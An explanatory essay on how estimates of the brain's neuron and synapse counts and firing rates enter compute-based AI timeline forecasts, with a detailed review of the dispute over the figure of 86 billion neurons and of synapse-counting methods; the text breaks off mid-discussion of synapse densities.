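# Counts of human neurons, synapses and spikes, and what their revisions do to compute-based AI timelines

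## How a count of brain cells becomes a date for advanced AI

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are based on the human brain. The forecaster estimates how much computation a brain performs, then estimates the year when computers will supply that much, or some multiple of it, at a price somebody will pay. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. The most elaborate is Ajeya Cotra's report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors, which forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. All these forecasts depend on measurements of how many nerve cells the brain has, how many junctions connect them, and how often the cells fire. Biologists have revised some of those numbers and still argue about others.

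### Neurons, synapses, spikes and FLOP/s

A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other cells and sends out electrical pulses. Branching fibres called dendrites receive the signals. A single long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's pulses away from the cell body and splits at its end into many terminals. A synapse is the junction where a terminal passes signals to another neuron, usually on a dendrite.

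Neurons signal through changes in voltage. Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

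Joseph Carlsmith considers this much close to settled science in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. But after consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, had the impression that current understanding of how the brain processes information with this machinery is extremely limited.

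A computer's work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s means the number of these operations per second. In 2020 a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, could perform roughly 10^14 (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform roughly 4 × 10^17. FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or how fast data moves around a machine. Carlsmith concedes that this is a serious gap, since a fast processor sits idle when it has no data to work on.

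### The basic product

The commonest way to get from biology to FLOP/s is a multiplication:

**synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike arriving at a synapse = FLOP/s**

Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate of the neurons that feed them gives the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second. The last factor is the number of arithmetic operations used to model each of those events. Its simplest value is one. Because a spike either arrives or doesn't, a model can represent its arrival with a single addition of the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage.

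With round numbers, 10^14 synapses × 1 Hz × 1 operation per spike = 10^14 FLOP/s, about what one V100 could do. If there are 10^15 synapses instead, the estimate rises to 10^15 FLOP/s. If neurons also fire at 10 Hz, it rises to 10^16, and with ten operations per spike it reaches 10^17, or about a thousand V100s. An error in any factor carries through to the product, and a precise value for one factor does not correct an error in another.

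The formula doesn't include the number of neurons, but the synapse count usually depends on it. Many authors multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, so 10^11 neurons with 10^3 synapses each give 10^14 synapses.

The inputs can vary widely between published estimates. Carlsmith collected several, including those of Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas, Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil and Max Tegmark, who all used some version of the same multiplication.

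| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Result, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 synapse operations |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | about 10^17 operations, at 5 bits per signal |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP |

Freitas then converted the bits to 64-bit words, which lowered the estimate to about 10^12. The estimates therefore range from about 10^12 to 10^17. Carlsmith attributes the spread mainly to different synapse counts and firing rates, since the methods hardly differ. In the table, the synapse counts vary by a factor of 100 and the firing rates by a factor of 200. Because all the estimates share an approach that could be wrong, agreement between any two is weak evidence for either.

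### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three, because three times three is roughly ten. People who work with brain estimates use these units because the quantities multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A tenfold error in any input therefore changes the sum of the logarithms by one. The logarithm of 10^14 is 14, so the worked example becomes 14 + 0 + 0 = 14 with the low inputs and 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 with the high ones.

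The logarithmic scale also gives a sensible middle. The midpoint between 10^13 and 10^17 on that scale is 10^15, which is 100 times the low end and one hundredth of the high end. The ordinary average of the two numbers is about 5 × 10^16, and it would barely change if the low end were a thousand times lower.

Three errors of one order of magnitude each add up to three orders, a factor of 1,000, only if they are all in the same direction. If they are independent, some will tend to cancel, and statisticians combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The typical combined error is then about 1.7 orders, or a factor of 54. But independence is doubtful for the brain. Spikes use energy, and Carlsmith raises the possibility that a very high synapse count and a high average firing rate would together need more energy than the brain can supply. In that case, the most extreme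 products are less likely than they appear from the separate ranges.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A wide range around a brain figure can mean quite different things.

Measurement error is the gap between a count and the true number in the brain examined. It can be large and last for decades. In a shorter summary of the study, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith gives the example of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Scientists widely accepted that there were ten glia for every neuron until better counting put the ratio at roughly one to one.

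Better counting methods can measure the variation between people more precisely, but they cannot reduce it. Carlsmith cites work that puts the variation in neuron number within a species at around 10 to 50 percent, and brain weights that range from 1,017 to 2,021 grams. That twofold range in weight is only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Variation between people also has a limited effect on a forecast, because nearly any healthy human brain would serve as the benchmark.

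Published figures do not always separate differences between people from the imprecision of the counting method. The best-known neuron count, which Carlsmith quotes as an average of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion for adult men, comes from more than one brain, so the "±" can include both.

It is also unclear which quantity matters. Even if biologists knew every synapse and every spike, they would still not know whether a computer has to track spikes, the chemistry inside each cell, or only the combined activity of large groups of neurons. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to imitate a brain at different levels of detail. Their figures ran from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Hardly anyone thinks the molecular level is necessary. But in an informal poll, participants at a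 workshop on the subject placed the required level somewhere between 10^18 and 10^25, a range of seven orders of magnitude, and they were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Settling the question requires a theory of what the brain is doing, or a working imitation of some part of it, and better microscopes alone won't provide either.

### How Moravec and Kurzweil got their dates

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina instead of counting spikes. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9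 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

The estimate depends mostly on the scaling step, which Moravec had earlier done differently. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he began with the same 10^9 for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and this raised the figure tenfold (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). (Carlsmith lists the 1988 estimate as 10^14, but Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* also puts it at ten trillion, or 10^13.) The increase did not come from a new neuron count. The counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would have given a ratio of only 1,000 and a brain figure of 10^12.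 The retina may also be an unreliable basis for the estimate, since it does much more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light.

To get a date, Moravec plotted how much computing a fixed sum had bought over the century and extended the curve. He reasoned that nobody would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitating one person when people are plentiful, so he looked for the date when a brain's worth of computing would become cheap. In 1988 he set the target at 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 machine, which he expected by about 2020 or 2030. He later changed it to 10^14 in a $1,000 machine, by about 2030. The later target requires a hundred times more computing per dollar, but the date barely moved because the price of computing had begun to fall faster in the meantime.

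The core of the method is converting orders of magnitude into years. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles at a steady pace, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. Moravec reports doubling times of two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by about 6.6, 5 and 3.3 years respectively.

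Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, used a higher figure and assumed a faster fall in computing prices. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that 10^16 calculations per second are enough to reproduce the functions of all the brain's regions, and he expects $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He puts a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection at 10^19 calculations per second (10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal). He also projects that the price of 10^16 calculations per second will fall from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, a factor of ten every 2.8 years. At that rate, even the thousandfold increase from 10^16 to 10^19 would delay his schedule by only a little over eight years.

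Kurzweil's famous dates are later than his dates for the hardware. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument of his book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. By its account, Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing indistinguishably from a person. The "Singularity", a profound expansion of intelligence as people merge with machines, would follow around 2045, when each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. AI Impacts found no clear reason for choosing a billion.

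Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), although a reader's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), reports that the book lowers his brain figure a hundredfold, to 10^14. The reviewer fitted a line to Kurzweil's price chart and found a tenfold gain about every five years. At that rate, the cut should move the date ten years earlier. If the review has the number right, the date never depended much on the brain figure.

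### Why later authors added the cost of training

By 2020 a $10,000 chip had about ten times the computing power that Moravec's 1988 figure called for, if we treat his "operations" as FLOP, which they only loosely match, but no machine had human-level ability. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized the old objection to hardware forecasts, that a computer also needs the right software. AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient"; he expected brain research to deliver the software in time. Moravec held that computer power set the pace of progress. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange published alongside the 1998 paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer power mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

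Machine learning made it possible to quantify the objection. Engineers now train most of an AI system's software instead of writing it by hand. The system makes a guess, receives the right answer and adjusts itself, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, likens to a massive amount of trial and error. Training therefore means running the system many times. One image classifier, ResNet-152, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about five million games in training. Moravec anticipated part of this in the 1998 paper, which describes factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power, training software that the makers then copy into every robot. But the date in that paper is still when a cheap machine could run the finished program.

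Cotra's forecast instead estimates when somebody could afford the training. It still uses the brain figure as a guide to how large the system must be, so any error in that figure carries through in full. If each run of the system takes ten times as much computation, the same number of runs also takes ten times as much, and if a larger system needs more examples too, the total grows by more than that. The forecast also depends on how much training a task requires, the price of computing, the yearly improvement in algorithms and how much money an investor would risk. Any of these estimates could be off by more than the neuron count ever was.

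How many months or years does a revised count of neurons, synapses or spikes move the forecast date? And have the forecasters who rely on such counts told their readers fairly how uncertain the counts are?

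## How many neurons the brain has, and the dispute over 86 billion

Most neuroscientists now cite 86 billion as the number of neurons in the human brain. The figure dates from 2009 and comes from the brains of four men. Before that the usual number was 100 billion, and earlier estimates varied far more. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely cites estimates of 3 billion from 1895 and a trillion from 1981, and dates agreement on 100 billion to about 1991. He also argues that the evidence for 86 billion is too limited to support it, and two researchers who count brain cells have replied.

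### The unsourced 100 billion

When the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel surveyed public knowledge of the brain, about 60 percent of college-educated people in Rio de Janeiro believed that we use only a tenth of it. She wondered whether the myth came from textbooks, which gave the brain 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia. In an interview, BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, she describes trying to find out who had counted the cells. She asked prominent neuroscientists and found no such count in the literature. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian magazine, traces both numbers to a 1979 statement by David Hubel, who won a Nobel Prize two years later.

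The figure of 100 billion was a fair sum of counts from parts of the brain, though nobody had measured a whole one. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, the paper behind the 86 billion, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) list earlier estimates of 3 to 26 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. For the cerebellum, a smaller structure under the back of the brain, they list 70 and 101 billion. They infer a total of about 75 to 125 billion, plus an unknown number elsewhere. The biologists R. W. Williams and Karl Herrup, who reviewed the subject in 1988, later put the average at about 100 billion on the web page *Control of Neuron Number and Stereology*. They assign 20 billion of these to the neocortex, which is most of the cortex.

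### Stereology

Nobody counts billions of cells one at a time. Researchers count a small sample and multiply.

In stereology, the sample comes from thin slices of preserved tissue. The researcher picks slices at a fixed interval from a random starting point, lays small counting frames over each slice at regular spacing, and focuses a microscope down through the tissue inside each frame. A cell counts only if it comes into focus within a set range of depths, which prevents double counting. The researcher then divides the count by the fraction of tissue sampled to get the total. In a common variant, the researcher measures the number of cells per cubic centimetre and multiplies it by the volume of the structure.

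Stereological estimates multiply a small count by a very large factor. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, give the details for four Danish brains. In one of them they sampled 0.5 percent of the slices, 0.002 percent of the area and 38 percent of the thickness, and counted 325 neurons. Dividing 325 by the product of those fractions gives about 8.6 billion. Doubling that, evidently for the two hemispheres, gives the 17 billion they report for the cerebrum (the brain without its cerebellum and brainstem), so each neuron they counted represents about 52 million.

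They put the sampling error at only 4 or 5 percent, which is reasonable if every part of the structure had a fair chance of selection. That is harder to ensure when the tissue is uneven. In Danish men, the back of the cortex has nearly twice as many neurons per cubic centimetre as the front, so a sparse or badly placed sample can produce a large error. Azevedo and colleagues thought the whole human brain was too large and too uneven to count by stereology.

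Tissue also shrinks during preparation, so a researcher who measures density in shrunken slices and multiplies by the original volume will overestimate the total. And people disagree about what they see under a microscope. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a review of more than 100 studies, found that published densities for the same cell type and region often had standard deviations above 50 percent of the mean.

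### The isotropic fractionator

In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method, the isotropic fractionator, that removes the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. "Isotropic" means the same in every direction.

For the 2009 count, Azevedo and colleagues preserved each brain within a day of death and cut it into three parts: the cerebellum, the cerebral cortex with the white matter beneath it (mostly axons), and the rest. They ground the tissue in a detergent solution that breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, then shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread. They stained the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, counted them in a few drops of known volume, and scaled the count up to the full volume of liquid. Since each brain cell has one nucleus, this gave the number of cells.

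To find out how many of the nuclei belonged to neurons, they added an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. They checked at least 500 nuclei per sample, worked out the share with NeuN, and multiplied it by the total number of nuclei. One brain took four to six weeks.

Several of the method's possible errors would make the count too low. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* that grinding may burst some nuclei, so those cells go uncounted. Azevedo and colleagues also left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut it at different levels. And some neurons have no detectable NeuN, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Walløe and colleagues report about 28 million Purkinje cells, which is 0.04 percent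 of the neurons that Azevedo and colleagues counted in the cerebellum. The other neuron types known to lack NeuN are also too few to matter much to a total in the tens of billions.

Other laboratories have tested the method against stereology, DNA measurement and automated cell sorting. *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues, 2023) cites three such comparisons as validation, including one on chimpanzee visual cortex and one on day-old chicks. It also cites a test in which three experimenters counted mouse brains and got consistent results. Castro-Fonseca works with Lent, but rival specialists broadly agree. Walløe and colleagues, who are stereologists, found an average of 19 billion neurons in their four Danish cerebrums, with a range of 16 to 24 billion, compared with the 17 billion or so that Azevedo and colleagues found outside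 the cerebellum. Walløe and colleagues also accept that the fractionator can give reliable totals as long as the stain identifies the cells correctly.

These tests show that the method can work, but they can't show that it worked equally well on every human brain a laboratory later applied it to.

### Nine brains

The four men in the 2009 study died aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, without dementia or neurological disease. They had an average of 86.1 billion neurons. The cerebral cortex, including its white matter, made up 82 percent of the brain's mass but had only 16.3 billion neurons, or 19 percent of the total. The cerebellum made up 10 percent of the mass and had 69.0 billion, or 80 percent, nearly all of them tiny granule cells. The rest of the brain had fewer than a billion. The total therefore depends mainly on the cerebellum, where a 25 percent error would exceed the cortex's entire count.

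In 2013 Carlos Humberto Andrade-Moraes and colleagues, working in Lent's group, used the same method in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Their healthy comparison group was five women aged 71 to 84, who had an average of 67 billion neurons.

Lent gave Goriely the individual counts for the women's brains. Goriely's requests for the men's counts went unanswered, so he calculated them from the lowest count, highest count, mean and standard deviation that the paper gives for the four men's brains. The mean determines the sum of the two missing counts, and the standard deviation determines the difference between them.

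| | Men, 2009 | Women, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each brain, billions | 78.8, 79.7, 90.3, 95.4 | 62.1, 63.3, 67.3, 72.0, 72.1 |
| Mean | 86.1 | 67.3 |
| Standard deviation | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Mean brain mass | 1,509 g | 1,291 g |
| 95% interval for the mean | 73.1 to 99.0 | 61.5 to 73.1 |

The 8.1 in the paper's "86.1 ± 8.1 billion" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the four counts differ. How well they pin down the average for all men is a separate matter, and Goriely calculates it with a textbook formula:

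**95% interval = mean ± t × standard deviation ÷ √n**

Here n is the number of brains. The multiplier t is about 2 for a large sample but 3.18 for four brains, because a sample that small also gives a poor estimate of how much people vary. For the men, 8.1 ÷ √4 is about 4.1, and multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of 13 billion. For the women, 4.7 ÷ √5 is 2.1, t is 2.78, and the margin is 5.8 billion. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true mean.

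The two intervals barely touch, at 73 billion, and every man in the sample had more neurons than any of the women. The means differ by 19 billion, with a 95 percent interval, calculated the same way, of roughly 7 to 31 billion. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if both groups came from one population and people vary as little as these nine did.

The formula also assumes random sampling, but the 2009 sample was not quite random. Azevedo and colleagues write that they included the 71-year-old because his brain had about as many cells as the others and slightly more neurons. Choosing a brain for its result tends to make the spread look smaller than it is. If his was the brain with 95.4 billion neurons, as their wording suggests, the three younger men's brains average 83 billion.

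### What might separate the men from the women

Goriely considers brain mass, age, sex and laboratory error as explanations for the gap between the men's and women's averages, and finds none of them convincing. Mass is the most plausible. The men's brains were 17 percent heavier, and if neuron counts rise in proportion to mass, women's brains as heavy as the men's would average about 79 billion neurons, closing about 60 percent of the gap. Goriely objects that the heavier brains among the five women did not have more neurons: the lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. But five brains are too few to establish a pattern or rule one out. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, with 43 brains, found that heavier lobes of the cortex did have more neurons.

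The four men also seem to have had unusually large brains. The brains of the 32 men in the 2023 study, which came from the same São Paulo bank, averaged 1,304 grams. If the number of neurons scales with mass, a male brain of that size would have about 74 billion, so the 2009 average would be too high for typical men even if the team counted perfectly.

Age explains less, even though the women were about 20 years older on average. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found no decline in cortical neurons between the ages of 25 and 87. A larger Danish study, summarized by Walløe and colleagues, found a 9.5 percent loss between 18 and 93, but at that rate a 20-year age gap would account for a difference of only 2 or 3 percent. Another Danish study found no overall loss of granule cells in the cerebellum with age.

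The evidence on whether men have more neurons than women is mixed. The Danish study found 23 billion neocortical neurons in men and 19 billion in women. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found 10.3 and 10.0 billion, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, though they studied only 11 women. Goriely knows of no evidence that men and women with brains of equal weight have different numbers of neurons.

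Castro-Fonseca and colleagues report 12.4 billion neurons in the cortical grey matter of the 2009 men and 11.8 billion in that of the 2013 women (they count six women, not five). The difference is about half a billion, while the whole brains differ by 19 billion. Most of the gap must therefore be outside the cortical grey matter, and only the cerebellum has enough neurons to account for it. This weakens the explanation based on mass, which should affect the cortex too. It also weakens the explanation based on sex, because earlier work in Lent's group found no difference between men's and women's cerebellums.

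Laboratory error becomes more plausible. Goriely mentions differences in dissection, dehydration and the delay after death. A staining or grinding problem confined to the cerebellum would produce the pattern in these figures, although there is no direct evidence of one. This will be hard to check because Azevedo and colleagues dissolved both hemispheres of the men's brains, so nobody can recount them in slices.

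### The replies from Lent and von Bartheld

Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends that estimate. He says the fractionator provided real evidence where there had been only a traditional figure, and he puts the new total about 15 percent below the old one. In response to criticisms of sample size and method, he stresses that postmortem research on human brains is complicated and depends heavily on markers found in every cell of a given type and in no other type. He argues that good counts are useful for studying development and disease, and he recommends caution in using them.

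The difficulty of the work is a fair reason for a small sample, but it doesn't narrow the interval. "Around 86 billion" is also an odd figure to defend for the human brain, since Lent's own group found an average of 67 billion in the only other set of whole brains. The nine brains together average 76 billion.

Christopher von Bartheld, an expert on the history of cell counting, replied in 2025 with "Understanding and Misunderstanding Cell Counts of the Human Brain". According to a 2026 blog post, *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature*, he agrees that it would be absurd to claim every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons. He argues that brains differ, but that rough estimates and ranges are still worth seeking. The post lists sex, age, brain mass and life history as sources of variation. For example, people with Down syndrome may have 40 percent fewer neurons, and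 malnutrition before or after birth can impair the growth of neurons.

Goriely had already answered one version of this argument. *How to count cells* (2015), a comparison of the two counting methods, suggested that biological variation might account for differences of 25 percent or more. Goriely replied that variation that large should also have appeared within each group, where the standard deviations were only 9 and 7 percent of the mean.

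Von Bartheld's side has a stronger case than that answer suggests, because nine brains may understate how much people differ. Among the 43 brains in the 2023 study, the standard deviation of the cortical neuron count was 17 percent of the mean. If whole-brain totals vary that much, random samples of four and five brains would differ by as much as these samples did about one time in thirty. The men's heavy brains make a difference that large more likely.

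The blog post's suggestion about wartime hunger is weaker. It says some of the women were born during the Second World War or shortly after. But the women had died by 2013 aged 71 or older, so they were born by 1942 at the latest. None was born after the war, and only the youngest could have been born during it. Early malnutrition in general remains a possible explanation, because most granule cells form after birth. Walløe and colleagues report that the number in each half of the cerebellum increases from 6 billion to 38 billion between one month and about ten months of age. Hunger in infancy could therefore affect the cerebellum, where the women's counts are low, but showing that it did would require evidence about these women's infancies.

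Goriely is right about the statistics. With only four men sampled, the average is uncertain by at least about 13 billion neurons, and quoting a single figure for "the human brain" ignores half of the available data. He hasn't shown that 86 billion is wrong for men, nor does he claim to have. Neither reply adds a new whole-brain count, which would be needed to settle the dispute.

### A larger disagreement about the cortex

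The dispute over 86 billion has drawn attention away from a bigger discrepancy. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues compare their cortical count with several others, including stereological counts by Haug and by Pakkenberg and Gundersen (the Danish study of neocortical neurons), and Ribeiro and colleagues' fractionator count of one woman's brain.

| Study | Method | Brains | Cortical neurons, billions |
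|---|---|---|---|
| Haug, 1987 | stereology | 81 | about 13 |
| Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997 | stereology | 94 | 23 in men, 19 in women |
| Azevedo and colleagues, 2009 | fractionator | 4 | 16.3, or 12.4 in grey matter alone |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2013 | fractionator | 1 | 9.3 |
| Andrade-Moraes and colleagues, 2013 | fractionator | 5 or 6 | 11.8 |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, 2023 | fractionator | 43 | 10.2 |

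The 2023 count leaves out the medial temporal lobe, but that region, on the inner side of the cortex, is too small to explain a twofold difference. Ordinary variation between people cannot explain it either. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives 7.2 to 14.4 billion cortical neurons per person for the Brazilians in the 2023 study and 14.7 to 32 billion for the people in the Danish study, so the two ranges do not overlap.

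The amount of cortex was about the same in both studies. The four lobes of the Danish men's neocortex add up to about 514 cubic centimetres, and the Brazilian cortex weighed 485 grams on average. But the Danish team found about 37 million neurons per cubic centimetre in the frontal lobe, and the Brazilian team found 19 million per gram. Either the tissue differed or at least one team's method was off by a lot. Shrinkage could have inflated the Danish density, and burst nuclei could have lowered the Brazilian one. However, side-by-side tests of the two methods showed no such disagreement, and Haug got a low count with stereology, so the choice of method can't be the whole explanation.

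Counts for the cerebellum disagree in a similar way. Walløe and colleagues cite a stereological count of 109 billion granule cells in 19 Danish men, while the 2009 paper reported 69 billion neurons. Adding the 109 billion to the 23 billion for the neocortex gives a total of 132 billion neurons for Danish men, well above the top of Goriely's range. Goriely looked only at studies that counted whole brains, so his intervals don't reflect this disagreement.

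### The trillion glia

The other number in Hubel's statement, one trillion glia, was much less accurate. It gives the 10:1 ratio of glia to neurons that Carlsmith cites as an example of measurement error. Azevedo and colleagues counted only 84.6 billion non-neuronal cells, including those of blood vessels. Von Bartheld, Herculano-Houzel and a colleague recount in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) that the error lasted half a century. They went back to the original microscope studies and found that these had always supported a ratio of about 1:1, with 40 to 130 billion glia.

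Some parts of the brain have high ratios of glia to neurons. In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, an earlier study found 17 glia per neuron. Azevedo and colleagues found 11 non-neuronal cells per neuron in the regions outside the cortex and cerebellum, but only 0.23 in the cerebellum, where most neurons are. They point out that a 10:1 ratio for the whole brain would require nearly a trillion glia in the regions outside the cortex and cerebellum. They counted fewer than 8 billion non-neuronal cells there.

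The textbook figures for neurons and glia had equally poor references, but the neuron figure was 16 percent above the 2009 count, while the glia figure was about twelve times too high. Poor references are a reason to check a number, but they don't indicate how large its error is.

Plaza-Alonso and colleagues tested the cell ratio more directly in 2026, using samples from one area of the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, in two men and a woman aged 53 to 66. They built three-dimensional images of the tissue with a confocal microscope, which records sharp images at successive depths, and labelled each nucleus. Of 13,473 cells, 31 percent were neurons, 44 percent glia and 25 percent blood-vessel cells, or 1.5 glia per neuron. Because the method keeps the cells in place, the team could also measure how the share of neurons varied by layer, from 11 percent in the outermost layer of the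 cortex to 55 percent in the layer below it.

This count can establish proportions in the area it sampled, but it can't give a total for the brain. The team examined about 0.39 cubic millimetres, less than a millionth of the cortex, and none of the cerebellum. Scaling the 4,135 neurons they counted up to a whole cortex would give only about 5 billion, half the lowest average from any of the larger studies.

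### How wide the range is

Goriely thinks the exact number of neurons seldom matters, because most papers that quote 86 billion never use it again. But estimates of the brain's computing power often use it to calculate the number of synapses, so the useful measure for them is the ratio between the high and low figures. Goriely's two intervals together span 61 to 99 billion, a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. Raising the upper limit to the Danish figure of 132 billion widens the range to a third of an order of magnitude. The revision from 100 billion to 86 billion lowered the count by 0.07 orders of magnitude.

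## How many synapses the brain has

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. Complete wiring maps exist only for a few small animals, such as the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain by the fruit-fly method would take 17 million years. Every total for the human brain is therefore extrapolated from very small pieces of tissue, and the totals differ much more than neuron counts do.

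### Two ways to get a total

One method is to count the synapses in a small volume of tissue and scale up:

**synapses per cubic micrometre × cubic micrometres of tissue = synapses**

A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a cubic centimetre contains 10^12 cubic micrometres. The other method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron.

The dispute over neuron numbers affects only the second method. If a forecaster replaces 100 billion neurons with 86 billion and keeps the same number of synapses per neuron, the total falls by 14 percent. The density method doesn't use the number of neurons, but the density at one spot may not hold elsewhere.

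The second method can also lead to errors. People rarely count the synapses on individual neurons. They usually divide a total synapse count by a total neuron count, so the resulting ratio is safe to use only with that same neuron count.

### Counts from thin slices

The most direct estimate for the neocortex is from Tang and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*. They used stereology, as the Danish neuron counters did, but with an electron microscope. They divided each neocortex into four regions, estimated each region's volume, and counted the synapses in small blocks of its tissue. Multiplying synapse density by volume gave an average of 164 trillion synapses (1.64 × 10^14) per neocortex in five young men.

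The standard deviation was 17 percent of the mean, or about 28 trillion. With five brains, that gives a 95 percent interval for the mean of roughly 129 to 199 trillion. Tang and colleagues attribute 66 percent of the variance to imprecision in their own method, so the standard deviation of the men's true totals may have been only about 10 percent of the mean. They also checked whether synapses disappear between death and preservation. In a dog, a cow and three pigs, delaying preservation by two days lowered synapse density by 3.9 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

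*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) gives a similar total of about 150 trillion synapses, but it reviews stereological work, so its figure may not be an independent count.

The often-quoted figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron seems to come from this total of 150 trillion. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database of biological measurements, quotes a 2005 article by David Drachman that cites the review for 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 connections each. Dividing 150 trillion by 20 billion gives 7,500, close to Drachman's figure. But multiplying 7,000 by the 10.2 billion cortical neurons in the 2023 Brazilian count gives only 71 trillion synapses, less than half the original total.

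### Volume electron microscopy

A synapse is easy to miss in a single thin slice, especially if the slice cuts it at an awkward angle. Volume electron microscopy produces a stack of images through a block of tissue, so researchers can follow each synapse from one image to the next and count all of them in a known volume. Javier DeFelipe's group in Madrid uses an instrument that shaves about 20 nanometres off the block with an ion beam, photographs the fresh surface, and repeats this a few hundred times.

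Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, used this method on the medial entorhinal cortex, part of a region that connects the neocortex with the hippocampus. The tissue came from two men and a woman who died aged 40 to 66. The team identified 12,974 synapses in 63 stacks of images. After excluding incomplete synapses and those that touched certain edges of the counting box, they found an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre. Layer averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.47, but the differences could be due to chance. Densities were also similar across the three people.

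The group has surveyed other regions of the human brain with the same methods. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues list 0.49 synapses per cubic micrometer for one layer of area 21, in the temporal lobe, and the same density for area 24, on the brain's inner surface. They give 0.45 for the primary visual cortex, 0.44 for an area that handles touch, and 0.54 to 0.76 for the tip of the temporal lobe. In one part of the hippocampus, the density ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

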